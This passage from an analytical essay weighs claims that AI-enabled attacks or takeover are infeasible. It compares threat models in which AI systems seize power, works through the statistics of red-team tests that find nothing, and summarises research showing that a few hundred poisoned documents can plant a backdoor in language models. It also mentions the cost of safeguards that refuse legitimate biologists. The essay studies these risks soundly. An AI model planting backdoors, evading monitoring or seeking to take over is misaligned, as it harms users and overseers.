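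In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that AI will gain it slowly because organisations are careful where mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars have taken more than two decades because safety limited how quickly developers could expand practice on real roads. Learning more about medicine or economics requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let AI systems speed those up much. They also predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

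If all this is right, people will have time to audit and monitor AI systems and correct the ones that misbehave. But Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that takeover will always be impossible. They write that they don't know what will come after the world they describe, and they don't say how long it will last.

Their May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), proposes making society more resilient instead of restricting what companies may release. It also discusses why governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. The same reluctance weakens Buterin's argument, because air filters protect people only if someone pays for them.

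The arguments assume very different attackers. The table compares these attackers with the one in *AI 2027*, and some entries are inferred from examples in the arguments.

| Argument or scenario | Number of systems | Speed | Human helpers | Hidden or open | Cost of discovery to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI depends on industry | One or many | Strikes before robots can replace workers | Needed, but unwilling | Open once it strikes | Loses power, parts and money |
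| People would switch it off | One, in a known place | Slow enough for people to react | None who would protect it | Noticed in time | Shutdown |
| Defenders have AI (Buterin) | One leader with strong rivals | Years of growth, then a sudden attack | Some, but not everywhere | Hidden until the attack | A war it may partly lose |
| RAND on extinction | Not specified | Long enough to hunt down survivors | Needed at first, then none | Hidden until too late to stop | The plan fails |
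| *AI as Normal Technology* | Many, none far beyond people | Decades | Owners and operators who stay in charge | Monitored | Correction or withdrawal |
| *AI 2027* | Many copies acting together | Years of preparation, then hours | Companies and officials who trust it | Hidden | High early on, low by the end |

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, thinks most of these assumptions will soon be out of date. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI systems will begin to improve themselves in a feedback loop, and that the resulting models will make calculations about what AI "can't possibly do" irrelevant. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. On self-driving cars, it replies that teenagers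 learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades reflect how inefficiently current AI learns from data, which could improve. The project also sees no reason why the best human persuaders should mark the limit of persuasion.

The reply about driving is good because it shows that poor learning may partly explain a delay that Narayanan and Kapoor blame on safety. The figure about doctors is weaker evidence, because a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides what to do. The use of AI advice can therefore spread quickly without doctors giving up control.

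AI Futures Project also borrows the computer scientist James Mickens's joke that a good password will probably protect you unless your enemy is Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency, in which case nothing will. The group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's defences suit ordinary criminals, while a hostile superintelligence would be more like Mossad, so the best plan is to avoid creating one. This is a fair criticism of defences designed for weak attackers, but the joke omits attackers of intermediate ability. RAND's scale, for example, has several grades of attacker below the top one, and an AI system could be far more capable than a criminal gang and still lose to a prepared government.

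The group's reply in turn assumes that AI can speed up AI research without soon hitting another bottleneck, such as a shortage of chips, and that the gains will carry over from software to the physical world. The group admits that robots and factories present more barriers, but expects AI to help overcome them by giving technical advice and getting officials to cut red tape. It therefore relies on people to grant the permits and build the factories. For these advances to lead to a takeover, the improved systems must also be hostile, and nobody else's AI can be close enough behind to stop them.

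The prediction at least has dates, unlike the claim that a superintelligence "would find another way". The group wrote in mid-2025, so by its prediction the feedback loop should begin between 2027 and 2035. If it does, the speed of AI research will be fairly easy to observe, but that speed alone won't show how long a system would need to build and run an industrial economy without people.

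## What can a failed attempt prove?

Sceptics about AI threats often argue either that past attempts have failed or that the harm requires many difficult steps. Elementary probability shows that the strength of both arguments depends heavily on how many tries an attacker gets.

### No success in n tries

Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To get an upper bound on p, statisticians ask how large it could be before such a run of failures had less than a 5% chance of happening:

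(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. After 30 failures, the 95% upper bound is about 10% per try. If the true chance is 10%, an attacker with 20 tries succeeds at least once with probability

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

Thirty failures in a row therefore can't rule out an attack that would probably work for anyone willing to try 20 times.

Doctors have used this formula for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths or even no complications. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero events do not mean zero risk. The formula applies only when nobody succeeds, so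 it doesn't apply to the Active Site trial, where a few people in both groups succeeded.

The bound is also a poor estimate of the true chance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new dye for medical scans that 167 patients have received without a serious reaction. The formula gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, but the old dye caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Someone who expects the new dye to be about as safe as the old one, and very probably no more than five times as risky, gets an upper bound of 0.11%.

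Someone who has failed 30 times to guess a 128-bit key knows that the chance per guess is far below 10%, but they know this from mathematics, not from the failures. For a new route to harm, there may be no comparable knowledge to start from, and the starting assumption can then determine the result. After ten trials with no events, Winkler and colleagues get upper bounds from almost zero to 24%, depending on which standard "neutral" assumption they choose.

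*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this reasoning to tests in which people try to get harmful answers from AI models. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 prompts without one. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 10,000 will pass the same test 95% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones, which may include the catastrophic ones.

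A failed attempt is also stronger evidence if the testers would probably have succeeded against a dangerous model. Suppose they succeed with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If less skilled testers succeed with only 20% of dangerous models and the same 10% of acceptable ones, their failure lowers the odds by just 11%. Kaur therefore wants testers to try their method on a model known to have the dangerous capability, and to publish how often it works. Laboratories often build such models, she writes, but almost never report the success rate.

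### Chains of steps

An attack with many steps is more likely to succeed if the attacker can retry each step, as in the earlier example of a seven-stage weapons project. If an attack has six steps and each try has an even chance of success, the chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%, with one try per step and (1 − 0.5⁵)⁶, or 83%, with up to five tries per step.

The second figure applies only if the attacker keeps all earlier progress after a failure. In that case, completing the six steps takes 12 tries on average. If every failure sends the attacker back to the beginning, it takes 126. An attacker working on a computer can often save a copy of the work, whereas one spoiled batch may set a laboratory back by months.

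Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show how much this matters for tests of AI agents. They reanalyse a 2024 test in which researchers started two of Google's Gemini models at each of four milestones in a task, ten times per milestone. Each model failed all 40 times. Counting each try at a milestone separately, they find that 40 failures show an agent's chance of finishing the task is below 1% over at least 169 tries if each failure sends it back to the start, but over only ten if it keeps its progress.

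Both figures depend on the assumption that an agent does no better after reaching a milestone by itself than after the researchers start it there. The test can't check this assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work which found that testing milestones separately can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

### When these sums mislead

The table shows how the result for six steps, each with an even chance, changes with the assumptions.

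| Assumption | Chance of completing all six steps |
|---|---|
| One try per step | 1.6% |
| Up to five tries per step | 83% |
| Up to five tries per step, except for one step that allows only one | 43% |
| Materials for ten tries in total, progress kept | 38% |
| Thirty tries in total, progress kept | Over 99.9% |
| Thirty tries in total, each failure sends the attacker back to the start | 19% |
| One hidden cause decides every step | 50%, with any number of tries |

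In the extreme case in the last row, half of all attackers have some insight that gets them through every step, and the other half lack it and can't pass any. A randomly chosen attacker still has a 50% chance at each step, but the steps are no longer independent. Compared with the simple sums, extra tries help the attacker less, and a long chain gives the defender less protection.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the related point that an AI agent's average pass rate doesn't show how its chance of success varies between tasks. An agent that passes 10% of its tries may have a 10% chance at every task, or it may always solve one task in ten and never solve the others. Twenty tries at one randomly chosen task give an 88% chance of at least one success in the first case but only 10% in the second. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues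 that layers of protection can depend on each other in ways that make an AI catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

Many failed tests are also less informative when they share a cause of failure. Cloudflare's engineers sent millions of Heartbleed requests to a quiet server, where the key was less likely to leak, so another million might have told them little. When an expert bases each prompt on the model's previous answer, Kaur counts the whole series as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts. A second trial needs someone who starts afresh. After one failed trial, the exact upper bound on the success rate is 95%, which rules out almost nothing.

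Even prompts that testers write in advance are often variations on a few templates. If there are m versions of each prompt and the results for versions of the same prompt have correlation ρ, then n prompts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 25 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 150, and the upper bound rises from 0.6% to about 2%.

Some failures also stop the attacker from trying again. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p, and that each failure has a chance c of ending the attacker's efforts through arrest, injury or the loss of materials. The chance of ever succeeding, even with no other limit on the number of tries, is

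p / (p + (1 − p)c).

If p is 10% and c is 20%, this comes to 36%, compared with 88% for twenty tries with no risk of arrest. That risk seriously limits anyone who has to work in secret with physical materials, but it hardly affects an attacker who tests software on a private computer. An arrest also stops only one attacker. Twenty separate attackers with one try each again have an 88% chance of at least one success, unless the early failures put everyone on guard.

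### What if the argument is wrong?

A calculation can also give a very low risk because it contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates the probability of a catastrophe, the result is only the probability given that the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

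P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose that a sound argument gives a risk of one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the risk given a flaw is one in a hundred. Then

P(X) ≈ 10⁻⁹ + 10⁻² × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

or about one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. An argument that something is impossible sets P(X | A) to zero but leaves the second term unchanged. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), Alexander similarly separates the confidence that an argument gives from the lower confidence a person should have after allowing for mistakes in it.

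Experts' arguments are probably flawed more than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Serious mistakes also occur when the stakes are high and the theory is well understood. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15 because their model left out the reactions of one form of lithium.

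Even a formal proof can start from a false assumption. *The HACMS program* describes CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) that its designers had proved correct. An automatic testing tool still found bugs in a part of CompCert that the proof did not cover and in the proof's assumptions about the hardware. After about six processor-years of searching, the tool found no errors in CompCert's middle stage of translation, where it had found errors in every other compiler, so the proof was valuable within its limits.

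Ord and colleagues' main example is the safety of particle colliders. In 1999 physicists estimated that a collider in New York State had a chance below two in a billion per year of producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one mistake was 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

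The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the case for its safety. The Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. They published a corrected bound on the risk of one in a trillion per year. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* later disputed this correction, partly because it relied on a ratio of less than one in 1,000 when the earlier work supported only one in ten.

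None of these mistakes gave a positive reason to think the collider was dangerous. This is the main weakness in applying the formula, because the result depends on P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues admit nobody has much idea what that is. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the total would be only two in a billion. Anyone who uses the formula to raise a risk estimate should explain why the harm would be reasonably likely if the argument failed.

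A claim that an AI threat is infeasible usually assumes a certain kind of attacker, so it can fail if a stronger attacker turns up. The harm may then be quite likely, as with a cipher that only a government can break. But if the claim rests on a law of physics and the flaw is an arithmetic error, the harm may well still be impossible.

One objection that Ord and colleagues answer is that an unknown flaw could just as well mean that the risk is lower than the expert said. They reply that an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the true risk to be lower and a great deal for it to be higher. This reply works only for extreme estimates. The formula makes little difference to someone who puts the risk at 10%, and it lowers the estimate of someone who is nearly certain of disaster.

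Another objection is that the problem never goes away, because no argument is certain to be sound. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the problem. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the total in the example falls to about one in 100 million. The arguments have to be independent, because two tests that assume the same impatient attacker would both fail for the same reason.

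Critics also worry that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without some plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. In reply to a similar objection, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

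### Warnings that nothing can refute

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a single successful attack refutes the claim that a system is secure, but no observation refutes the claim that it is insecure, because the attack may not have happened yet. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, had used a six-letter password at a large online shop for 15 years without trouble. Even another 15 years without trouble wouldn't refute the warning that such passwords are unsafe.

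If nothing can refute a warning, people keep adding precautions and never drop any. Users are told to choose a strong, different password for every account. Herley notes that following this advice for 100 accounts would mean memorising as much random information as the first 1,362 digits of pi. Each rule may be enough to stop some attack, but it doesn't follow that every rule is necessary.

Herley proposes that a warning state the time period and conditions under which it would turn out false. The phrase "given a sufficiently motivated attacker" doesn't qualify, because whenever an attack fails, someone can say that the attacker was not motivated enough. Among the alternatives he considers is claiming that an attack can happen instead of that it will, but nobody can observe that something cannot happen. Proofs don't help much either, because observation can expose their wrong assumptions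 about attackers only when they underestimate what attackers can do.

"AI will eventually let a novice make a biological weapon" and "a superintelligence would find another way" are both warnings of this kind. But the asymmetry is weaker than Herley suggests, because an infeasibility claim that doesn't describe the attacker is just as hard to refute. A commenter on *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, made much the same point by asking "insecure to whom, your neighbor or the NSA?"

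Failures can also count against a warning without strictly refuting it. Suppose somebody warns that at least 5% of untrained volunteers can complete a task within two months. If that were true, the chance that 60 volunteers would all fail would be at most 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Sixty failures would therefore be good evidence against the warning, provided the volunteers worked independently. Herley accepts tests like this, but he objects to warnings that give no figure, date or conditions to test.

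In a 2015 column for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, the security specialist Dan Geer denies that each day without a major internet attack makes one less likely. He gives an example of an attack that was avoided only by luck. In September 2001, a fast-spreading virus called Nimda was opening back doors in computers across the internet, while an older virus that made modems repeatedly call the emergency number was still circulating. Geer thinks that anyone who had combined the two could have shut down emergency lines across the United States, but nobody thought of it.

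Geer's example shows that a quiet period can be due to luck, but he goes too far in treating it as no evidence. If the yearly chance of an attack were constant, ten quiet years would put a 95% upper bound of about 26% on it. That is weak evidence, but it counts against a prediction of an attack every other year. Geer's argument is much stronger when conditions are changing, because ten years without good AI tools are little evidence of what will happen in the next ten years with them.

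Spring, Moore and Pym question the standard that Herley applies. In *Practicing a Science of Security*, they argue that many complaints about security research rest on an older philosophy of science that later scholars have largely modified or rejected. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses a whole field because it contains some untestable claims. It is less helpful to an official deciding whether to pay for a safeguard, who still needs to know what evidence would show that it is unnecessary.

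*Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes refining security claims through counterexamples, as scientists refine theories. When an attack succeeds, researchers should revise the claim to specify what it still covers. This works well for ciphers and software, where a counterexample is usually harmless and easy to produce. For a biological weapon or a takeover, a counterexample would be the disaster itself, so the claims have to include predictions that smaller, safer tests could disprove beforehand.

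## How have past claims and past warnings turned out?

Some claims that an attack was impractical can now be checked against events, as can some warnings that gave a date which has since passed. The two examples of each below were chosen because they are well documented, so they do not show how often either kind of prediction fails. People tend to remember the most striking failures, and nobody keeps a full list of the other predictions.

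Calculating a failure rate requires collecting predictions beforehand and scoring all of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* does this for forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records did about equally well. Those questions were about the next few years, so the results are weak evidence about claims that an attack can't be done at all.

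### Killer drones

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that recognise people's faces and kill them with small explosive charges. In the film, terrorists soon get hold of the drones and carry out mass killings. *Drone Swarms*, a US government publication, reports that the film had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist behind the film, wanted a treaty to ban such weapons.

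Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, replied in IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) that the film was "very much science fiction". He agreed that the technology already existed, but he objected to four assumptions the film made about governments, defences and terrorists. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes them.

| What Scharre thought the film assumed | How it looked by late 2026 |
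|---|---|
| Governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction | Armies use autonomous drones against soldiers and vehicles, which is a different purpose |
| Nothing can stop the drones | Defences exist, but jamming works less well on drones that can fly without a radio link |
| Governments can't keep military-grade weapons from terrorists | Largely untested |
| Terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks | Armed groups have sent a dozen or so drones at once, far fewer than in the film |

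Russell and three colleagues answered Scharre point by point. In his last reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018), Scharre wrote that the two sides agreed about what was technically feasible and disagreed largely about politics and institutions. He mentioned an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones. He expected armed groups to mount larger attacks with more autonomous drones, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

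Russell and Scharre agreed more than the titles of their articles suggest. In Breaking Defense's *Genocide Swarms & Assassin Drones* (2019), Russell said that a working prototype was already possible and that the remaining barrier was mass production, which a treaty with inspections could prevent. Scharre said that people would invest more in countermeasures as the threat grew. According to Mind Matters, he also conceded that nobody could keep terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

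Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report that a Ukrainian manufacturer had confirmed a battlefield test from about two years earlier. Ten drones reportedly flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and killed two Russian soldiers with no human in control. In August, Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) still treated the story as unconfirmed.

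That test was a one-off, but by July 2026 autonomous drones were regularly hitting Russian supply lines, according to Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026). Both armies have a strong reason to want drones that don't need a pilot, because jamming cuts the radio link between ordinary drones and their pilots. In September, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reported in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that the technology still can't completely replace the operator.

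Scharre's first article claimed that terrorists would not use autonomous killer drones for mass killing, and that has held up so far. But anyone who concluded from it that such drones were fiction was wrong within seven years. The attackers who used them were armies, which have factories, money and an urgent need. Almost none of the obstacles that Scharre says limit terrorist groups, such as the difficulty of getting military weapons, limit a state at war.

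### Poisoned training data

Poisoning an AI model's training data means planting material in it that makes the finished model misbehave. Researchers had done this to small models for years, but people commonly gave two reasons why it would be impractical with large ones. An outsider would struggle to get anything into a collection of billions of items, and a few bad items would have little effect among so many good ones.

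Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) that an outsider could have controlled 0.01% of either of two large collections of captioned images for $60 in 2022. They didn't poison the collections, and they warned the people who maintained them. The $60 is well within the $1,000 budget that RAND assumes for its weakest grade of attacker.

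Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, looked at the other reason. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and tried to plant a harmless fault in each. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to do this at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest.

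The number of documents the attack needs stays roughly constant as models grow, so growth doesn't protect them. In the largest models, the 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker needs to control a certain percentage of the data. If that were so, an attack that takes 250 documents on the smallest model would take over 5,000 on the largest, and models would become safer as they grew.

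These results undermine both reasons for calling poisoning impractical, but they don't show that an attacker could seriously damage a leading commercial model. The planted fault only made the models produce gibberish. Leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters, and their developers filter the data and train the models further afterwards. Getting material into a collection is also only part of the cost of a useful attack.

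### An attack by the end of 2013

In December 2008 the WMD Commission, which the US Congress had set up after the September 2001 attacks, published *World at Risk*, a report on nuclear and biological terrorism. The commission's staff had interviewed more than 250 officials and experts. The report opens with the forecast that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. The commission thought a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one.

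The kind of attack most readers would have imagined did not happen. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. In 2013, people mailed American politicians letters containing ricin, a poison made from a plant. Those letters killed nobody, though someone could cite them to defend the forecast.

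The forecast was vague enough to make this defence possible, because it could cover very different events with very different probabilities. Henry Sokolski, one of the nine commissioners, told the Arms Control Association (*WMD Commission Issues Findings*) that the prediction depended on a government estimate under which a letter bomb that killed one person could count. The commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010) repeated the warning and described the likely attack as one that would "fundamentally change the character of life" in democracies.

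One fatal attack in the 19 years from 1990 to 2008 would suggest, at a constant rate, a chance of

1 − e^(−5/19) ≈ 0.23

for another within five years. The commission's figure of over 50% was therefore more than twice the historical rate, even if an attack as small as the anthrax letters counted. The commission did argue that the rate was rising, because biotechnology was spreading and terrorists were looking for such weapons.

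The forecast also applied only if the world failed to act in time, so its defenders could say that the world did act. That is harder to believe because, in its January 2010 report card, the commission gave the government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack and said that the risk had continued to grow. Later efforts may have helped, but nobody has shown that they prevented an attack.

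The commission's argument was weakest in its account of the attacker. The commission wrote that biological weapons were "well within" the present capabilities of the al Qaeda network, but in the next sentence it wrote that al Qaeda would acquire the capability if it recruited skilled bioscientists. A group that still has to recruit the scientists doesn't have the capability yet. The Japanese cult's failures in the 1990s had also shown that recruiting scientists may not be enough.

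Still, one uneventful period is only modest evidence against a forecast of "more likely than not". Suppose the commission meant 55% and a sceptic would have said 10%. Five uneventful years would then be twice as likely on the sceptic's view (90%) as on the commission's (45%). That is a reason to move towards the sceptic's view, but someone who began with strong grounds for siding with the commission could reasonably still do so.

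### A $400 bet

The astronomer Martin Rees wagered that, by the end of 2020 at the latest, the world would see the start of a disaster from "bioterror or bioerror" that caused a million casualties in six months. By "bioerror" he meant an accident with the same effect as an attack. In 2017 the psychologist Steven Pinker bet $400 against him, with the winnings going to charity.

*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), an article the two men wrote together, sets out their reasons. Pinker thought an extreme event of a kind that had never happened was unlikely. He argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge and discipline to engineer a pathogen. Rees answered that one success is too many if the damage spreads around the world, and that a long run of gradual progress can make people too confident.

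Covid-19 then killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the winner depended on whether the virus came from an animal or escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts favoured an animal origin, which would have made Pinker the winner, but the two agreed to wait for better evidence.

In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a test. According to Ridley, a science writer who favours the laboratory explanation, Rees would win if two of 11 listed public health agencies said by the end of 2024 that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker (2024) explains in *Betting men* that they took the test from a forecasting website to settle their bet, which had been too vague. The Metaculus question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved "No", so Pinker won on the agreed terms.

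Ridley thinks the wrong man won. He argues that hardly any of the 11 agencies had a reason to take a position, whatever the truth was. Pinker himself told Ridley shortly before the deadline that he put the probability of a laboratory leak at 0.6, and wrote that winning would not settle the scientific question. However, 23 of the 27 original members of a World Health Organization advisory group conclude in *COVID's origins* that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

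Ridley is right that the test measured what agencies were willing to say, which is a poor guide to where the virus came from. But the two men needed a test that would give an answer by a known date, and better evidence might never have arrived.

The dispute is of limited use for judging attackers, because nobody in it argues that a terrorist released the virus. If it leaked from a laboratory, the leak was an accident, so nobody had misjudged an adversary's skill or patience. Rees would then have been right about the danger of biotechnology, and Pinker would still have been right, for those years, that few capable people want a catastrophe. Because their bet covered both terror and error, a win for Rees would not show which had occurred.

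### Why feasible attacks often don't happen

Most feasible attacks never take place, and economics explains a good part of this. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft asked why most internet users come to no harm each year although nearly all have some weakness a criminal could use. A criminal who wants to make a living attacks huge numbers of people at once, so the method has to be profitable on average, whereas security advice usually describes one attacker studying one victim.

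Their example is a bank customer whose password is the name of a dog. If finding out a dog's name costs c, a fraction p of customers use one as a password, and each such account yields G, the attack pays only if

p × G > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one customer in 1,000 has a password based on their dog's name, each account yields $500, and finding a dog's name costs $2. The attacker would spend $2 per customer to gain an average of 50 cents, losing $1.5 million over a million customers. The weak passwords therefore stay safe from professional criminals for years, but not from a jealous former partner who already knows the dog's name.

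In his essay *This World of Ours* (2014), James Mickens jokingly divided attackers into Mossad and everyone else to mock security researchers who design against exotic attacks that nobody would bother to use on an ordinary person. The division works well for ordinary people because the strongest attackers have no interest in them. It is less reassuring for a bank, a power company or an AI laboratory, which those attackers do have reasons to target.

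Even when attackers are interested, they tend to choose simple methods. Much academic work on fooling machine-learning systems assumes an attacker who calculates exactly which tiny changes will mislead the system. In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) compared this assumption with what companies see in practice. They found simple tricks, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo, in fraudulent web pages that had confused a commercial detector. They want researchers to include the attacker's costs when describing a threat.

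Even if a sophisticated attack is impractical, as claimed, the target may still be vulnerable because a simple attack works. Attackers' preference for easy methods also helps explain why they exploit only about 1.4% of newly recorded software flaws.

Olvera applies similar reasoning to biological weapons, based on interviews with people who have worked in biosecurity for decades. These weapons are hard to make and poorly suited to almost any practical purpose. The attacker can't control when or where a disease spreads, and can't vaccinate supporters without revealing the plan. Bombs, guns, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. AI may make some of the biological work easier, but it also helps people plan those other attacks, so Olvera doesn't think it has yet changed which kind of attack they would choose.

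The number of people with the means is very uncertain. Olvera asked two experts how many people in American universities could misuse the genome of a virus. One estimated 6,000 to 10,000 and the other 40 to 70. They disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person using a laboratory at night over a long period. Given this range, the lack of attacks could mean that almost nobody can carry one out, or that thousands can but don't want to.

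### When the costs fall

All these explanations of rarity depend on what attacks cost at the time, so they may no longer hold if AI makes attacks much cheaper. In the example of the dog's name, nothing changes if the cost falls from $2 to 60 cents, because the attack still loses money. If it falls further to 40 cents, the attack becomes profitable against every customer at the bank. Someone who tracked only the number of attacks would see no warning before the change. The cost of breaking DES fell in a similar way for two decades before anyone did it in public.

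This reply is strongest for crimes that people commit for money and can repeat with little effort, including much cybercrime. Even for these crimes, the gain G may fall soon after the cost does, because Florêncio and Herley's attackers compete for the same victims and banks can respond to a wave of thefts by changing their rules.

It applies less neatly to biological weapons, because a disease that is easier to produce is still impossible to aim. An attacker with a political goal would therefore have much the same reasons as before to prefer a bomb. But Rees mainly feared a deranged loner who thinks there are too many people in the world and doesn't care who gets infected. That person wouldn't mind the lack of control, and the difficulty of the work may be the main obstacle. The rarity of past attacks is decent evidence about political attackers but poor evidence about such a loner. Olvera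 accepts that new technology "can shift the math", and gives automated laboratories and a larger number of angry, displaced people as examples.

### What each mistake costs

Underestimating attackers leads people to skip safeguards that were worth having, while overestimating them leads people to pay for ones that weren't. To compare the two errors in a hypothetical case, a safeguard that costs $50 million a year and would prevent an attack that does $100 billion of damage is worth buying if the yearly chance of that attack is above one in 2,000.

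| True yearly chance | Estimate | Decision | Average yearly loss from the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Buys the safeguard | $50 million spent to avoid $10 million of expected damage: $40 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Does without it | $100 million of expected damage to save $50 million: $50 million |

The two mistakes cost about the same on average here, but they look very different to the people who make them. An unnecessary safeguard shows up in the budget every year, while leaving out a necessary one will most likely seem a sensible saving for decades, until an attack costs $100 billion. If the damage included a million deaths or a permanent loss of human control, few people would think it enough to compare average costs.

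Overestimating attackers can harm research, and this harm is easy to overlook. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it relaxed the ban in 2017. Supporters said the experiments helped scientists prepare vaccines, while critics feared an accident or a theft. Rees and Pinker want better security at laboratories that handle lethal pathogens, but they warn that proof of a leak in Wuhan could lead to "crippling, overbroad regulation".

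They cite an estimate that premature death takes 1.65 billion years of life worldwide every year. If a restriction delayed by one year advances that would have prevented a ten-thousandth of that loss, 165,000 years of life would be lost. Nobody could identify the people who died because of the delay, so the decision would take little account of them. Safeguards on AI models cause a smaller harm of the same kind whenever a biologist with a legitimate question gets a refusal or a weaker model.

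Exaggerated warnings can also distract from other dangers. Sokolski thought his fellow commissioners should have spent more time on exports of American nuclear technology to countries that couldn't protect it. When the commission published its forecast, Jane Harman, who chaired a House subcommittee on terrorism, said it was "time to retire the fear card".

Pinker suspects that concern for their reputations leads people to exaggerate threats, because the public sees pessimists as serious and optimists as complacent. That pressure is real, but a company that wants to release a product, or a laboratory that wants to continue its experiments, has a financial or professional reason to prefer reassuring estimates.

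## What should an infeasibility claim say about its attacker?

Readers can compare a reassuring estimate with an alarming one only if both describe the attacker. Researchers and public bodies have written several guides to testing AI systems and reporting the results. Together, they cover most of what an infeasibility claim should include, but they leave some important gaps.

### What existing documents require

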